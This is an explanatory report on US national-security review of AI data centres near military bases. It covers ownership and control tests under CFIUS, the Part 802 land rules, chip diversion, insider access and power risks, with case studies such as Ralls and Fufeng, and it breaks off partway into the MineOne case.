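# National-security review of AI data centres near defence installations: ownership, chip supply and location

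## What is being reviewed, and what could go wrong at such a site?

An AI compute facility is a data centre built mainly to train or run artificial-intelligence models on many specialised chips. The largest facilities cost tens of billions of dollars, draw as much electricity as a city and contain equipment that the United States tries to keep from its rivals. Some are near a defence installation, meaning a base, range, arsenal, depot or similar site under military control. Governments have begun to ask who owns these facilities, where their equipment came from, whether their chips are still inside and what is nearby. A security review is an official examination of any of these points for national-security risk. Much of this law is American, though Australia, the United Kingdom, India, Malaysia and China have their own versions.

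### From the chip to the campus

AI data centres compute with GPUs, chips that perform very many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers mount GPUs in servers, alongside ordinary processors and network links, and stack the servers in cabinets called racks. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes one standard rack, Nvidia's NVL72. It holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall on about half a square metre of floor, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

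AI chips produce too much heat in too small a space for air to cool them. Instead, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it to large chillers outside the building. If the chillers stop, the computing stops too. Analysts can also identify a facility by its chillers in satellite pictures, so an owner gains little by keeping the address secret.

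Fast network links join the racks so that they can work on one task together. Stargate Abilene in Texas is an example of such a site at full size, and is the main site of a building programme led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put its computing equipment at 824 megawatts in November 2026, spread over eight buildings, with a capital cost of $31.2 billion and the capacity of about a million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit of measurement). Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 per cent to the power needed, which is consistent with the 1.2 gigawatts that the developer, Crusoe (2025), announced for the whole campus. For comparison, Seattle uses about one gigawatt on average.

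Developers choose sites for their power supply. Distance from users hardly matters for most work, because a signal takes roughly 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer. So the big campuses go to places with gas, wind, open land and willing officials, and open land has often suited air forces too. One such place is Abilene, where Dyess Air Force Base lies just west of the city. The base houses more than half of the country's B-1B bombers, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Dyess Air Force Base, Texas*. The military's REPI Program, which conserves land around bases, lists the new B-21 bomber among the base's future aircraft.

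### Who controls which layer

No single company controls all of Stargate Abilene. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) reports that the energy company Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, but has no further role. Crusoe constructs and operates the buildings. It first funded them through a $3.4 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure (Crusoe, 2024). The venture grew to $15 billion the next year, and the bank JPMorgan supplied $9.6 billion of loans, according to TechSpot. Oracle owns the chips but does not operate the facility. OpenAI uses the chips, and its customers send questions to models that run on such machines. These customers have remote access, meaning they use chips over a network without possessing them.

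(The published sums do not fit together neatly. TechSpot reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on chips for the site, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for the entire campus. A reviewer who wanted to know how many chips to expect inside would have to start by settling that.)

Each layer gives its holder a different kind of power. The party that runs the substation can cut the electricity but cannot read the data stored on site. A technician with a badge may be able to connect a device to the equipment without owning any of it. A lender ordinarily has no say in daily operations unless the borrower defaults and the lender takes the building. A tenant who rents computing by the hour may learn nothing about the neighbouring air base, but may train a model for which the chip-exporting government would not have let the tenant buy chips.

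Names on a register do not settle who holds a layer, either. A company's beneficial owner, the person or state that ultimately controls it or profits from it, may not be the one listed. President Biden's order on a cryptocurrency mine in Wyoming, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (2024), named two Delaware companies, a British Virgin Islands partnership and a British Virgin Islands company whose majority owners were ultimately Chinese nationals. Ordinary finance can be nearly as opaque. Crusoe's announcement about Abilene names Blue Owl as the manager of the funds that invested, but does not name the investors in those funds. That is normal practice and no sign of wrongdoing, but a reviewer may have to trace those investors too.

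The size of foreign stake that triggers scrutiny varies considerably between laws. Proposed federal rules on foreign-held farmland would require disclosure of upstream foreign investors with an interest of at least 10 per cent, the National Law Review reported in August 2026. Florida bars public electric utilities from knowingly supplying large facilities held by certain foreign owners, but its law presumes control only at 25 per cent. A 15 per cent investor could therefore require disclosure under the federal proposal but fall below Florida's threshold.

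### Four kinds of harm

A foreign buyer or tenant close to a base could collect intelligence or expose military activity to surveillance, which is the reason the US Treasury gave for screening land deals, as SpaceWar reported in 2024. A data centre would make good cover because heavy power use, fibre-optic cable, fenced ground and round-the-clock staff are normal for one, and outsiders cannot easily inspect its machines. Near Dyess, a data centre used this way could continuously record when bombers leave and what they transmit, which a passing satellite could not. The usual example is the Wyoming cryptocurrency mine less than a mile from a nuclear missile base, although Biden's finding concerned what its equipment might do and did not allege actual spying.

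**Access from within.** An owner, supplier or employee may reach the data, the AI models or the machinery that keeps the site running. The best-documented case involves employees. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to service US Defense Department computer systems, supervised by American "digital escorts". ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the skill to follow what the engineers were doing. It also reported that the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter documenting a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. Congress later banned anyone in China and other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems. The case concerned maintenance of government cloud systems, and harm had not been established when the Pentagon's investigation began. It does show that a cleared supervisor is a weak safeguard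 when the person being supervised knows far more.

Suppliers are a similar concern. US investigators intercepted and took apart mining machines from the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain to learn whether Beijing could access them remotely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Homeland Security thinks Chinese firm's Bitcoin mining chips could be used for espionage*. An intruder could also disrupt a site without touching the chips, by taking over its cooling controls, which an AI data centre depends on more than a supermarket does. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing for developers, cites attackers who took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026 and raised the temperature until shops had to throw out stock.

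An AI developer would most fear losing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because whoever copies them can run the model. Such a theft is harder to rule out at a gigawatt site because many people work there before it opens, and Epoch AI says that vetting everyone on such projects is hard. Crusoe had about 3,000 people on the Abilene site each day in May 2025 and expected nearly 5,000.

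**Diversion of chips.** An export licence is government permission to send controlled goods, such as advanced AI chips, to a given buyer or country. Diversion means moving those chips to a buyer, place or use that the licence does not allow. The safeguard is chip custody, a record of who has held each chip, and where, from factory to disposal.

How much a thief could carry off depends on the hardware. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that separate H100 and H200 chips are portable enough to smuggle, while the huge WSE-3 from the American firm Cerebras is much harder to steal. Missing chips are also harder to notice at a large site. At a site with 400,000 chips, about what Crusoe designed the eight Abilene buildings to hold, an operator whose records were 99.9 per cent accurate could still lose track of 400, enough to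 fill between five and six NVL72 racks. The most likely route abroad may be resale rather than theft. A buyer could declare one data centre as the destination and resell the servers before anyone installed them.

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East, hitting two in the United Arab Emirates directly and damaging one in Bahrain with a nearby strike. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power failures, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence work. Iran's account of its own motives deserves some doubt, but the claim alone is a reason for caution about putting military computing in commercial buildings. When a data centre is next to a base, each endangers the other, because an enemy who wants to hit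 either one has a reason to fire at the area.

A data centre could threaten a nearby base's power supply without any hostile intent. It can consume far more power than the base or the surrounding town's grid can supply, as QOSHE's *The US Military Is Branching into Data Centers* (2026) points out. If both draw on the same lines, a fault or shortage caused by the data centre also affects the base. Prior (2026), in *Pentagon's Military Base Data Center Plans Draw Congressional Scrutiny*, reported alarm among lawmakers about such demand for both power and water. The concern rests mainly on the size of the loads. The effect on a particular base would depend on its own generators and on which users lose supply first in an emergency.

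### Which law answers which harm

Investment screening is a government's power to examine, attach conditions to or block foreign purchases and investments on security grounds. In the United States, this power belongs to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which is made up of several government departments. It can review a foreign takeover of an American business and, in some cases, a smaller stake. Separate CFIUS rules cover land. Two law-firm guides, ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* and Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026), describe the powers held by other agencies.

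| Harm | Main US legal tool | What brings it into play | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on a neighbouring base | Land rules within investment screening | A foreign person buys or leases property near a listed installation | CFIUS |
| Access through an owner | Investment screening | A foreign investor gains control, or a smaller stake in certain sensitive businesses | CFIUS |
| Access through a supplier or employee | Supply-chain, data-security and procurement rules | Equipment, services or staff have links to a country of concern | Commerce, Justice and Defense departments |
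| Diversion of chips | Export controls | A controlled chip crosses a border, or a company has reason to know of a forbidden use or user | Commerce Department |
| Attack or grid strain | Mostly ordinary permits and utility rules | A developer seeks planning consent or a grid connection | State and local governments, utilities |

CFIUS comes closest to examining everything. Its members include the departments of Defense, Commerce and Justice, and it can demand a mitigation agreement, which lets a risky deal go ahead under binding conditions that can cover equipment and staff as well as shares. But CFIUS can review only transactions that involve a foreign party. If an American pension fund bought every building at Abilene, CFIUS could not review the purchase, no matter how close the buildings are to the bombers or who wrote the software for the chillers.

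There is also a gap in the rules on suppliers. The Commerce Department has general authority over information technology from countries of concern, and it once indicated that it was developing rules specifically for data centres. Morgan Lewis noted that the department had published no draft by June 2026, and the firm could not tell whether it still planned to. Export controls are older and stricter, but they cover the chip and its user, so an official approving a shipment has no reason to check whether a cooling contractor could observe the nearby defence installation from the data centre's roof.

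The law firm Freshfields finds that investment screeners increasingly consider what a data centre enables, as well as who owns it. That can bring a site under review even where the law does not name data centres. But this broader screening does not mean that the same official reviews the chips, the suppliers and the grid connection.

The fullest review of a site may therefore be the one the developer's lawyers write. WilmerHale advises developers to check location, capital, suppliers and customers, and to keep checking through the life of the project. Perkins Coie's *National Security & Cross-Border Risk Checklist* (2026) has developers assess a location's risk separately from who owns the site. Law firms have an interest in making compliance look complicated, though the table above suggests that they are not exaggerating much. A private checklist is also limited because the developer pays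 for it and need not publish the answers.

Current policy covers physical attack less than the other risks. A 2025 executive order directed that AI data centres at Energy Department sites receive the status of "critical defense facilities", which leaves out nearly all private data centres. A bill from May 2026, the Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act, would go further by requiring the federal cybersecurity agency to identify which data centres count as critical infrastructure and draw up a strategy for defending them.

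## How do US authorities find out who owns and controls a data centre?

US authorities learn most of what they know about who owns a data centre from the buyer and the seller. A foreign investor can usually choose whether to tell CFIUS about a deal. The main reason to do so is that once the committee clears a deal, neither it nor the President will normally reopen it unless the parties misled officials or broke a condition. An investor who doesn't notify the committee avoids the paperwork but may have to sell the stake years later. The Treasury chairs the committee and the Director of National Intelligence is an ex officio member, so officials can check the parties' account against what the intelligence agencies know.

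### What brings a deal under CFIUS

CFIUS's present powers over businesses date from the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). CFIUS can review a deal that could give a foreign person control of any kind of US business, but it can review a smaller stake only if the business is sensitive and the stake carries certain rights.

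The regulations call a sensitive business a "TID US business", for technology, infrastructure and data. According to ArentFox Schiff, a data centre business can qualify if it develops critical technology, such as export-controlled computing hardware or AI systems, if its data centre counts as critical infrastructure because it shares a site with a submarine cable's landing point, or if it holds sensitive personal data about Americans. Wiggin and Dana's *Simplified Critical Infrastructure Matrix* (2020) lists other critical infrastructure that a data centre might contain, including public internet exchange points, where networks exchange traffic, and information services that directly serve listed military installations.

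These grounds don't fit an AI compute facility well. Abilene is hundreds of miles from the sea. The technology ground, as worded in *Mandatory declarations* (eCFR, the government's online code of regulations), covers a business that "produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates, or develops" critical technology. A company that only houses other people's chips does none of these things in the ordinary sense. The AI developer that rents the chips may well qualify, but it is a different business with different shareholders. A landlord could therefore hold billions of dollars' worth of AI buildings without counting as sensitive, in which case CFIUS could review a foreign takeover of the landlord but not a minority stake in it.

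If the business qualifies, the investor's rights matter much more than the size of the stake. Under the definition reproduced by FindLaw, it is enough for the investor to have access to important non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board (or the right to nominate someone to one), or a part in major decisions other than through voting shares. A 2 per cent investor with a board observer therefore comes under review, while a 9 per cent investor with only voting shares ordinarily does not. The observer could learn who the customers are, where the company plans to build next and what it spends on security.

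The parties to a deal must file in two situations. The first is when an investor takes at least 25 per cent of the votes in a sensitive business and a single foreign state holds at least 49 per cent of the investor. eCFR's *Substantial interest* sets both thresholds. The second is when the business works on critical technology that it would need US export authorisation to send to the investor or to certain of the investor's owners. The parties must file at least 30 days before they complete the deal. The penalty for not filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher, according to ArentFox Schiff. Investors from a few allied states are exempt from some of these duties.

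### From filing to decision

The parties can start with a declaration, a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days. Officials may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, say they cannot decide from the short form alone, or open a review themselves. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counted 140 declarations, of which 51 were compulsory. It cleared 92, asked for a full notice in 36 cases and could not decide in 11. Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* puts the share cleared at 66 per cent, down from 78 per cent in 2024. The short form is therefore somewhat risky for a buyer with complicated owners, who may spend a month on it and then have to file a full notice.

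A full notice begins a 45-day review. If officials need longer, they open an investigation of up to 45 more days, which they can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. A deal that involves critical infrastructure or a foreign government goes to investigation unless officials find that it will not harm national security. CFIUS can clear a deal, with or without conditions, but only the President can prohibit one. The President has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

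A CFIUS review is meant to take at most 120 days, but parties can restart it by withdrawing a notice and filing a new one. CFIUS received 207 notices in 2025 and investigated 114. Parties withdrew 61 and refiled 51 of those, mostly because officials had told them that the deal posed a risk and they wanted time to consider the proposed terms. The government also ran out of funding three times between October 2025 and April 2026, which paused the deadlines for more than 120 days in total.

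Few cases end in a prohibition. Seven of the withdrawn deals collapsed because CFIUS could find no adequate safeguards or the parties refused the ones it proposed, and three more ended for commercial reasons. The President ruled against two. CFIUS cleared 15 notices under mitigation agreements and counted 25 with measures or conditions of some kind. Several of the standard terms suit a data centre. They require the parties to keep named facilities and equipment in the United States, separate the computer networks, use only approved suppliers, ask before moving stored data, and appoint a security officer whom the government accepts. CFIUS can now demand a substantive reply to proposed terms within three business days, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

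Enforcing the terms takes much longer. At the end of 2025 officials were monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and they made 40 site visits that year. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* gives 79 visits for 2024. At the 2025 rate, each agreement would get a visit about once every six years on average. The long government shutdown in late 2025 may explain part of the drop. Officials also rely on outside auditors and company reports, but promises about who may enter a server hall or connect to a network are hard to verify remotely.

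It is unclear how much of this work concerns data centres. One notice in 2023, five in 2024 and six in 2025 concerned companies in the category that covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. That category includes businesses that own no large data centre, and a data-centre landlord might be listed under real estate. Outsiders cannot check individual cases because, with narrow exceptions, the law forbids CFIUS to reveal even that a company has filed.

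### Following control through funds, loans and leases

CFIUS defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the holder uses it. Those matters include selling the main assets, approving the budget, ending big contracts and dismissing senior managers. The examples in eCFR's *Control* show that the size of an investor's stake can be a poor guide to control. A foreign fund with 7 per cent of a company controls it if the fund can also terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 9 per cent has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 per cent does not have control if it has only one of seven board seats and the standard protections for minority shareholders.

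Officials also have to decide who is acting together. In another of the examples, five foreign investors hold 10 per cent each of an American company. They control it only if they have agreed, even informally, to vote as a block. A share register would not show such an agreement, so reviewers need other evidence, such as joint financing of the purchase or a government that backs several of the investors.

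Investors in a fund usually hold their stake in a company through a partnership. A general partner runs the fund, while limited partners supply most of the capital and usually have little say. A general partner with 2 per cent can have sole control of a fund in which two limited partners hold 49 per cent each. But if the limited partners can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three have control. An official therefore has to read the partnership agreement as well as the list of investors. JD Supra's *Definition of Foreign Person and Application to Investment Entities* also lists the fund's legal home, the location of its managers, and each investor's nationality and access to information as factors to check. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes a "nerve center" test, meant to keep funds registered in offshore tax havens out of the foreign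 category if their managers work in the United States.

When a foreign government owns part of a buyer through a chain of companies, officials multiply the stakes at each level. FindLaw's *Substantial interest* gives an example in which the government's share of the buyer comes to 36.75 per cent, consistent with a 75 per cent holding in a company that owns 49 per cent of the buyer. That share is below the 49 per cent threshold for compulsory filing. If the company in the middle owned 50 per cent of the buyer, it would count as the buyer's parent, the government's stake would stay at 75 per cent, and the parties could have to file.

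Loans and leases matter because a contract can give control. An ordinary secured loan does not make a foreign bank the owner of the business. CFIUS may review the loan if the borrower is close to default and the bank may take over the business, or if the loan comes with rights typical of a shareholder, such as a board seat or a share of the profits. If JPMorgan sold part of its Abilene loan to a foreign bank, CFIUS would ordinarily have nothing to review while the borrower kept paying. Renting a hall of servers does not give a tenant control of the landlord, but a tenant that leases an entire data centre business and makes nearly all its decisions may count as having acquired it.

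### A worked example

Suppose an American company, Prairie Compute, owns a data centre in Texas, far from any defence installation. The building contains a public internet exchange point, so the company counts as critical infrastructure. An investment fund called Northgate buys 10 per cent of Prairie's voting shares and receives one of seven board seats. A foreign state is a limited partner in Northgate. It supplied 60 per cent of the fund's money and has a seat on its advisory committee. An American general partner runs Northgate alone and picks its representative on Prairie's board.

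CFIUS probably cannot review this deal, although a foreign state provided most of the money. The American general partner controls the fund. The state's indirect stake also falls outside CFIUS's authority if it meets the conditions in eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*. The advisory committee must have no power over investments, and the state must not be able to choose or dismiss the general partner by itself. The state must also receive no confidential technical information about Prairie, hold no board rights there and take no part in its major decisions. The table shows how the result changes with different facts.

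| Change to the facts | Can CFIUS review the deal? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| The state receives confidential plans of the exchange point | Yes, as a minority stake in a sensitive business | No |
| The state can veto Northgate's investments and choose its board representatives | Yes, because the state now shares control of Northgate, which has a board seat at Prairie | No |
| The state has those powers, and Northgate can veto the dismissal of Prairie's senior executives | Yes, as foreign control, even if Prairie were not a sensitive business | No |
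| The state owns half of the general partner, and Northgate buys 25 per cent of Prairie | Yes | Yes, because both ownership thresholds are met |
| Prairie also designs chips that need an export licence for the state's country, and the state receives confidential technical information about them | Yes | Yes, because of the critical technology |
| The state can veto Northgate's investments, but Prairie has no exchange point and is not sensitive on any other ground | No, unless the stake gives Northgate control of Prairie | No |

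The purchase is a 10 per cent stake in all but one of these versions. The regulations treat stakes of 10 per cent or less more leniently if the investor is purely passive, but a foreign investor with a board seat is not purely passive. Nearly everything else depends on private contracts, so a full notice requires far more than a shareholder list.

A determined state investor could meet every formal condition and still influence the fund. The general partner knows who supplied 60 per cent of the money and will want that investor's money for the next fund too, so a telephone call from the state might have more influence than a formal veto. The definition of control is wide enough to include informal arrangements, but officials would have to find out about the call to apply it.

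### Deals that nobody filed

CFIUS also looks for deals that the parties did not report. Its staff use tips from the public, news reports, commercial databases, classified reporting and referrals from other agencies and Congress. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible cases and investigated 90. The Treasury opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. The parties to two others filed after officials contacted them. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes a fall in inquiries partly to the government shutdown.

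Nine requests out of thousands of possible cases could mean that nearly all the rest were harmless, or that CFIUS had too few people to check them. The published figures don't show which is true, or how many of the deals involved data centres. Since November 2024, a new rule has allowed CFIUS to demand the information it needs to decide whether an unreported deal comes under its authority. If the parties then refuse to file, any member agency can start a review.

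The president can block even small deals. In January 2026 President Trump blocked HieFo Corporation's $2.9 million purchase of a chip business from EMCORE, whose technology helps to connect data centres. The government may also need a court to enforce a presidential order. In February 2026 the Justice Department went to court to make two Chinese companies, both named Suirui, sell their interests in the American company Jupiter Systems, as such an order required. The department described it as the first such action in a federal district court, according to Dechert.

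### The greenfield gap

In a greenfield project, a company builds a new facility instead of buying an existing business. In an official example from the federal regulations, republished by CustomsMobile, a foreign company sets up a US subsidiary, arranges finance, builds a plant, hires staff and buys technology. Because the company has not acquired a US business, CFIUS cannot review the project as a takeover, although the land rules may apply.

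CFIUS could review a 10 per cent stake in Prairie if the foreign state in the example above gained a veto over Northgate's investments, but it would have no business acquisition to review if the same state built and wholly owned a data centre next door. This gap matters more for AI data centres than for most industries because so many of the centres are new. However, a foreign developer may want an American partner or may buy a company that already has permits, staff and customers, and either arrangement can give CFIUS a transaction to examine.

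President Trump's America First Investment Policy, issued in February 2025, called for stronger CFIUS authority over greenfield investments. Congress amended CFIUS's powers that December in the annual defence act. *NDAA Expands US Trade, Technology, and Security Regulations in 2026*, by Duffy, Ostrau and colleagues, describes a broader list of sensitive sites for the land rules, which member agencies must review every year, but lists no new power over greenfield projects. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the act's restrictions on American investment in countries of concern can cover greenfield projects there, so Congress had a model for a similar rule on foreign investment in the United States.

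Some states have gone further. Arkansas prohibits certain foreign parties from controlling data centres, and Florida's ban on supplying electricity to large facilities depends on who owns them. As ArentFox Schiff describes them, both rules can apply without a purchase, so they should cover new data centres as well as acquired ones. A federal court has held that CFIUS's authority does not displace a Texas law on critical infrastructure. These laws give a foreign developer a reason to choose another state, but they do not create a national review.

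### Allied investors and the fast track

Investors and their lawyers complain that the process deters investment from friendly countries. Investors from allied countries do much of the filing. Japanese investors submitted the most declarations in 2025, with 18, followed by investors from France with 14 and Singapore with 13. Chinese investors filed the most full notices, with 33, but that figure includes refilings. When each transaction is counted once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ranked highest.

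It is harder to show that the process drives investors away, because deals abandoned before filing leave no public record. Total cases rose from 325 in 2024 to 347 in 2025, which does not suggest a broad retreat by investors. But the median case that went to investigation took 91 days, excluding days lost to funding lapses, and a data-centre developer with a grid connection waiting may prefer an American investor who can close sooner.

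The investment policy called for closer scrutiny of China and easier terms for allied investors who "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries" (HSF Kramer, *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). It also promised a fast track based on "objective standards" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2026). The Treasury announced this fast track, called the Known Investor Program, in May 2025, started a pilot that year and asked for public comments in February 2026. Investors would give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they had a deal to file, so that officials could start their checks early.

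The proposed criteria for the CFIUS Known Investor Program do not formally restrict it to particular countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). An investor would need a history of dealing with CFIUS and few ties to adversary countries. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* says that officials would look for such ties in ownership, management, staff and supply chains. Pillsbury (2026) says that applicants would have to provide considerably more information than an ordinary filing requires, and expects the programme to benefit mainly frequent filers from low-risk countries.

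The Treasury launched a modernised filing portal in July 2026 (Paul, Weiss, *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal*, 2026), but the full fast track is not expected to start until 2027 (Fitzgerald, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, 2026). Advance vetting should help most with the slow work of tracing an investor's owners. Officials will still have to examine each data centre separately, because an investor's file does not show which contractors maintain the servers or what is next to the site.

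## What changes when the site is close to a defence installation?

The gap in CFIUS's authority over greenfield projects is narrower near certain defence installations, where the committee can review a foreign company's purchase of the land itself. Part 802 of the Treasury's regulations gives it this power, which covers undeveloped land as well as buildings.

Congress created the power in 2018, after the armed forces complained about projects they could not stop. *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes two of them. In one, an American company with substantial foreign financing bought land near an Air Force base, and the Pentagon worried that a foreign government could use the site to watch training there continuously. In the other, a foreign company started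 construction near one of only two ranges in the country suitable for certain kinds of training. CFIUS could not review either project because neither gave a foreigner control of a US business.

The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020) put the new power into effect. Most countries do less. According to the Atlantic Council's *China's ability to buy US land near military bases*, 18 of the 25 OECD members that screened foreign investment in 2023 did not review greenfield projects.

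### How the land rule works

Part 802 applies only to foreign persons, a term that covers foreign individuals, companies and governments, and any American company they control. FindLaw reprints two official examples of how the rules treat land bought through another company. In one, a foreign company buys an American company, which then buys land near a listed base. CFIUS can review the land purchase because the American company now counts as foreign. In the other, a foreign company buys all the shares of a firm whose only American asset is an undeveloped plot, which amounts to an indirect purchase of the plot. Investors with ties to Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United Kingdom may be exempt from some of the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*.

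Part 802 covers a purchase or lease only if it also gives the foreign person at least three of four rights over the land, even if the person never uses them: to enter it, to keep others out, to develop it and to attach fixed structures to it. Ownership or a long lease of a whole site ordinarily gives all four. A company that rents a few racks in someone else's building may be able to enter its own cage but have no right to build anything, and a customer with only remote access has no rights over the land. Part 802 can therefore apply to the landlord of an AI campus much more easily than to the companies that use its chips.

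The Code of Federal Regulations' *31 CFR Part 802* lists each installation by name and defines land within one mile of its boundary as being in "close proximity". For some installations, an "extended range" adds another 99 miles, for a total of 100. Both distances are measured from the installation's boundary, so a plot beside a large training range may be in the zone even if the nearest runway or radar is far away. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered real estate* also includes certain counties named in connection with particular installations, such as missile fields, and land that is part of certain ports.

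The two zones differ greatly in size. A circle with a 100-mile radius covers more than 31,000 square miles, according to the National Law Review, while one with a one-mile radius covers about three.

The rules have several exceptions, including one for single homes. The most important for a data centre is that land in a built-up area, as the Census Bureau defines it, is generally exempt from the 100-mile zone. The Treasury Department's *Are all real estate transactions in urbanized areas excluded from the regulations* explains that this exemption does not apply within one mile of a listed base. A foreign developer could therefore build in a town's industrial district 12 miles from a bomber base without a land review, but not on farmland the same distance away.

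Filing is voluntary, even for land right next to a base, as GAO's *Foreign Investments in U.S. Agricultural Land* (2024) notes. A newspaper report by Delaney, *US proposes control foreign land sales near 8 more military bases*, described government approval as a requirement, and GAO itself says an internal Pentagon instruction requires parties to declare such deals, but Part 802 imposes no such duty. Once a case is open, it follows much the same timetable as a business deal.

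Few land buyers file with CFIUS. In 2022, one of the 286 full notices it received concerned land. In 2025, according to Pillsbury, seven of the 207 full notices and seven of the 140 short declarations did.

### The expansion of late 2024

Part 802 depends on its lists of installations, which the Treasury made much longer in November 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFIUS Expands Military Base Land Deal Jurisdiction* (2024) describes the proposal that July to add 40 installations at one mile and 19 at 100 miles, and to move another eight. Those eight moved from the one-mile list to the 100-mile list, which is why GRIP's *CFIUS expands national security reviews of real estate deals near military bases* gives the final additions as 40 and 27.

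The National Law Review estimated that the proposed additions could bring more than 600,000 square miles under CFIUS jurisdiction. That is roughly the area of 19 circles with a 100-mile radius, so the estimate probably includes little adjustment for circles that overlap or extend over the sea, though even half that area would be larger than Texas.

Under the annual defence act of December 2025, CFIUS's list of sensitive sites may now include intelligence facilities and energy installations such as the national laboratories, according to Duffy and colleagues. White & Case's *Navigating the FY 2026 NDAA* says that the list could also include energy production facilities. Data-centre developers look for land near large power supplies, so in that case a site might come under review because of the power station that made it attractive.

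### Three plots of farmland

Suppose Meridian Compute, a developer from Singapore, wants to build an AI compute facility near an American air base. It is considering three plots of open farmland and would buy its chosen plot outright. The table shows whether CFIUS could review the purchase of each plot.

| Distance from the base's boundary | Base listed at one mile | Base listed at 100 miles | Base not listed |
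|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 miles | Yes | Yes | No |
| 12 miles | No | Yes | No |
| 120 miles | No | No | No |

In the last column, where the base is missing from the lists, CFIUS would have no authority over the land purchase, even if Meridian built within sight of the runway. The plot at 120 miles may still be within 100 miles of another installation, so a developer has to check the whole list and not just the nearest base.

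If Meridian instead bought an American company that already ran a data centre on the most distant plot, CFIUS could review the deal as a takeover, and distance would be only one of many considerations. If an American developer bought the nearest plot and Meridian rented racks from it, Part 802 would probably not apply, even if Meridian's staff visited the building every day.

### Ralls: wind farms and a right to reply

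The first of the three best-known cases predates Part 802. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four small companies that held the rights to build wind farms in Oregon. The sites were in or near restricted airspace around a Navy training range. Ralls planned to install turbines from Sany, a Chinese manufacturer where Ralls's owners were executives. CFIUS could not yet review purchases of land alone, but it could review this deal as a takeover because Ralls had bought existing companies.

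President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the wind farms in September 2012. The company sued, and in July 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had taken its property without due process. The court said officials should have told Ralls what they were deciding, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. It did not question the President's judgement about the security risk. The two sides settled in 2015.

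The ruling is of limited use to a foreign landowner in a dispute about a base. The most important evidence is likely to be what the base does and what someone nearby could learn about it, and the government can keep both classified. The owner may therefore receive accurate information about its own company but almost none about the risk.

### Fufeng: the base that was not on the list

In 2022 the American subsidiary of Fufeng, a Chinese food manufacturer, bought 370 acres near Grand Forks, North Dakota, for about $2.6 million, planning to build a corn mill there. The land was 12 miles from Grand Forks Air Force Base, which houses military drone technology and a space networking centre, according to the National Law Review's *Not a Covered CFIUS Transaction*. The county's administrator later valued the project at $800 million, a large sum for a county of 70,000 people.

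Fufeng filed with CFIUS voluntarily. CFIUS concluded that it had no jurisdiction because Fufeng had bought land rather than a business and the base was not on the lists. The Air Force then described the project as a security risk in a letter, and the city council abandoned it. *GAO Study Highlights Shortcomings in USDA Land Deal Information Sharing with CFIUS* reports that the development agreement ended in April 2023.

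So a city council with no intelligence staff and no federal order to follow stopped the project. It had some legal basis because its contract with Fufeng included national-security criteria. A city without such a clause would have been in a harder position, especially if the developer had already spent heavily on the site.

In May 2023 the Treasury proposed adding Grand Forks and seven other sites to the lists, and it added them that September. The Association of Defense Communities' *Next Steps in Addressing Foreign Investment Near Military Installations* (2023), a summary of a forum for towns with bases, calls this an "emergency update". The Treasury gave Grand Forks a 100-mile zone because Fufeng's land was 12 miles from the base, too far for a one-mile zone to cover. Dyess, the bomber base next to Stargate Abilene, was among the other seven sites, so foreign buyers of open land around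 Abilene have come under Part 802 only since 2023.

### MineOne: a mine beside the missiles

In June 2022, MineOne bought a 12-acre plot in a business park in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and fitted it out for cryptocurrency mining. The site was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which has Minuteman III nuclear missiles. MineOne filed with CFIUS only after a member of the public had reported the purchase and the CFIUS staff who look for unreported deals had investigated.

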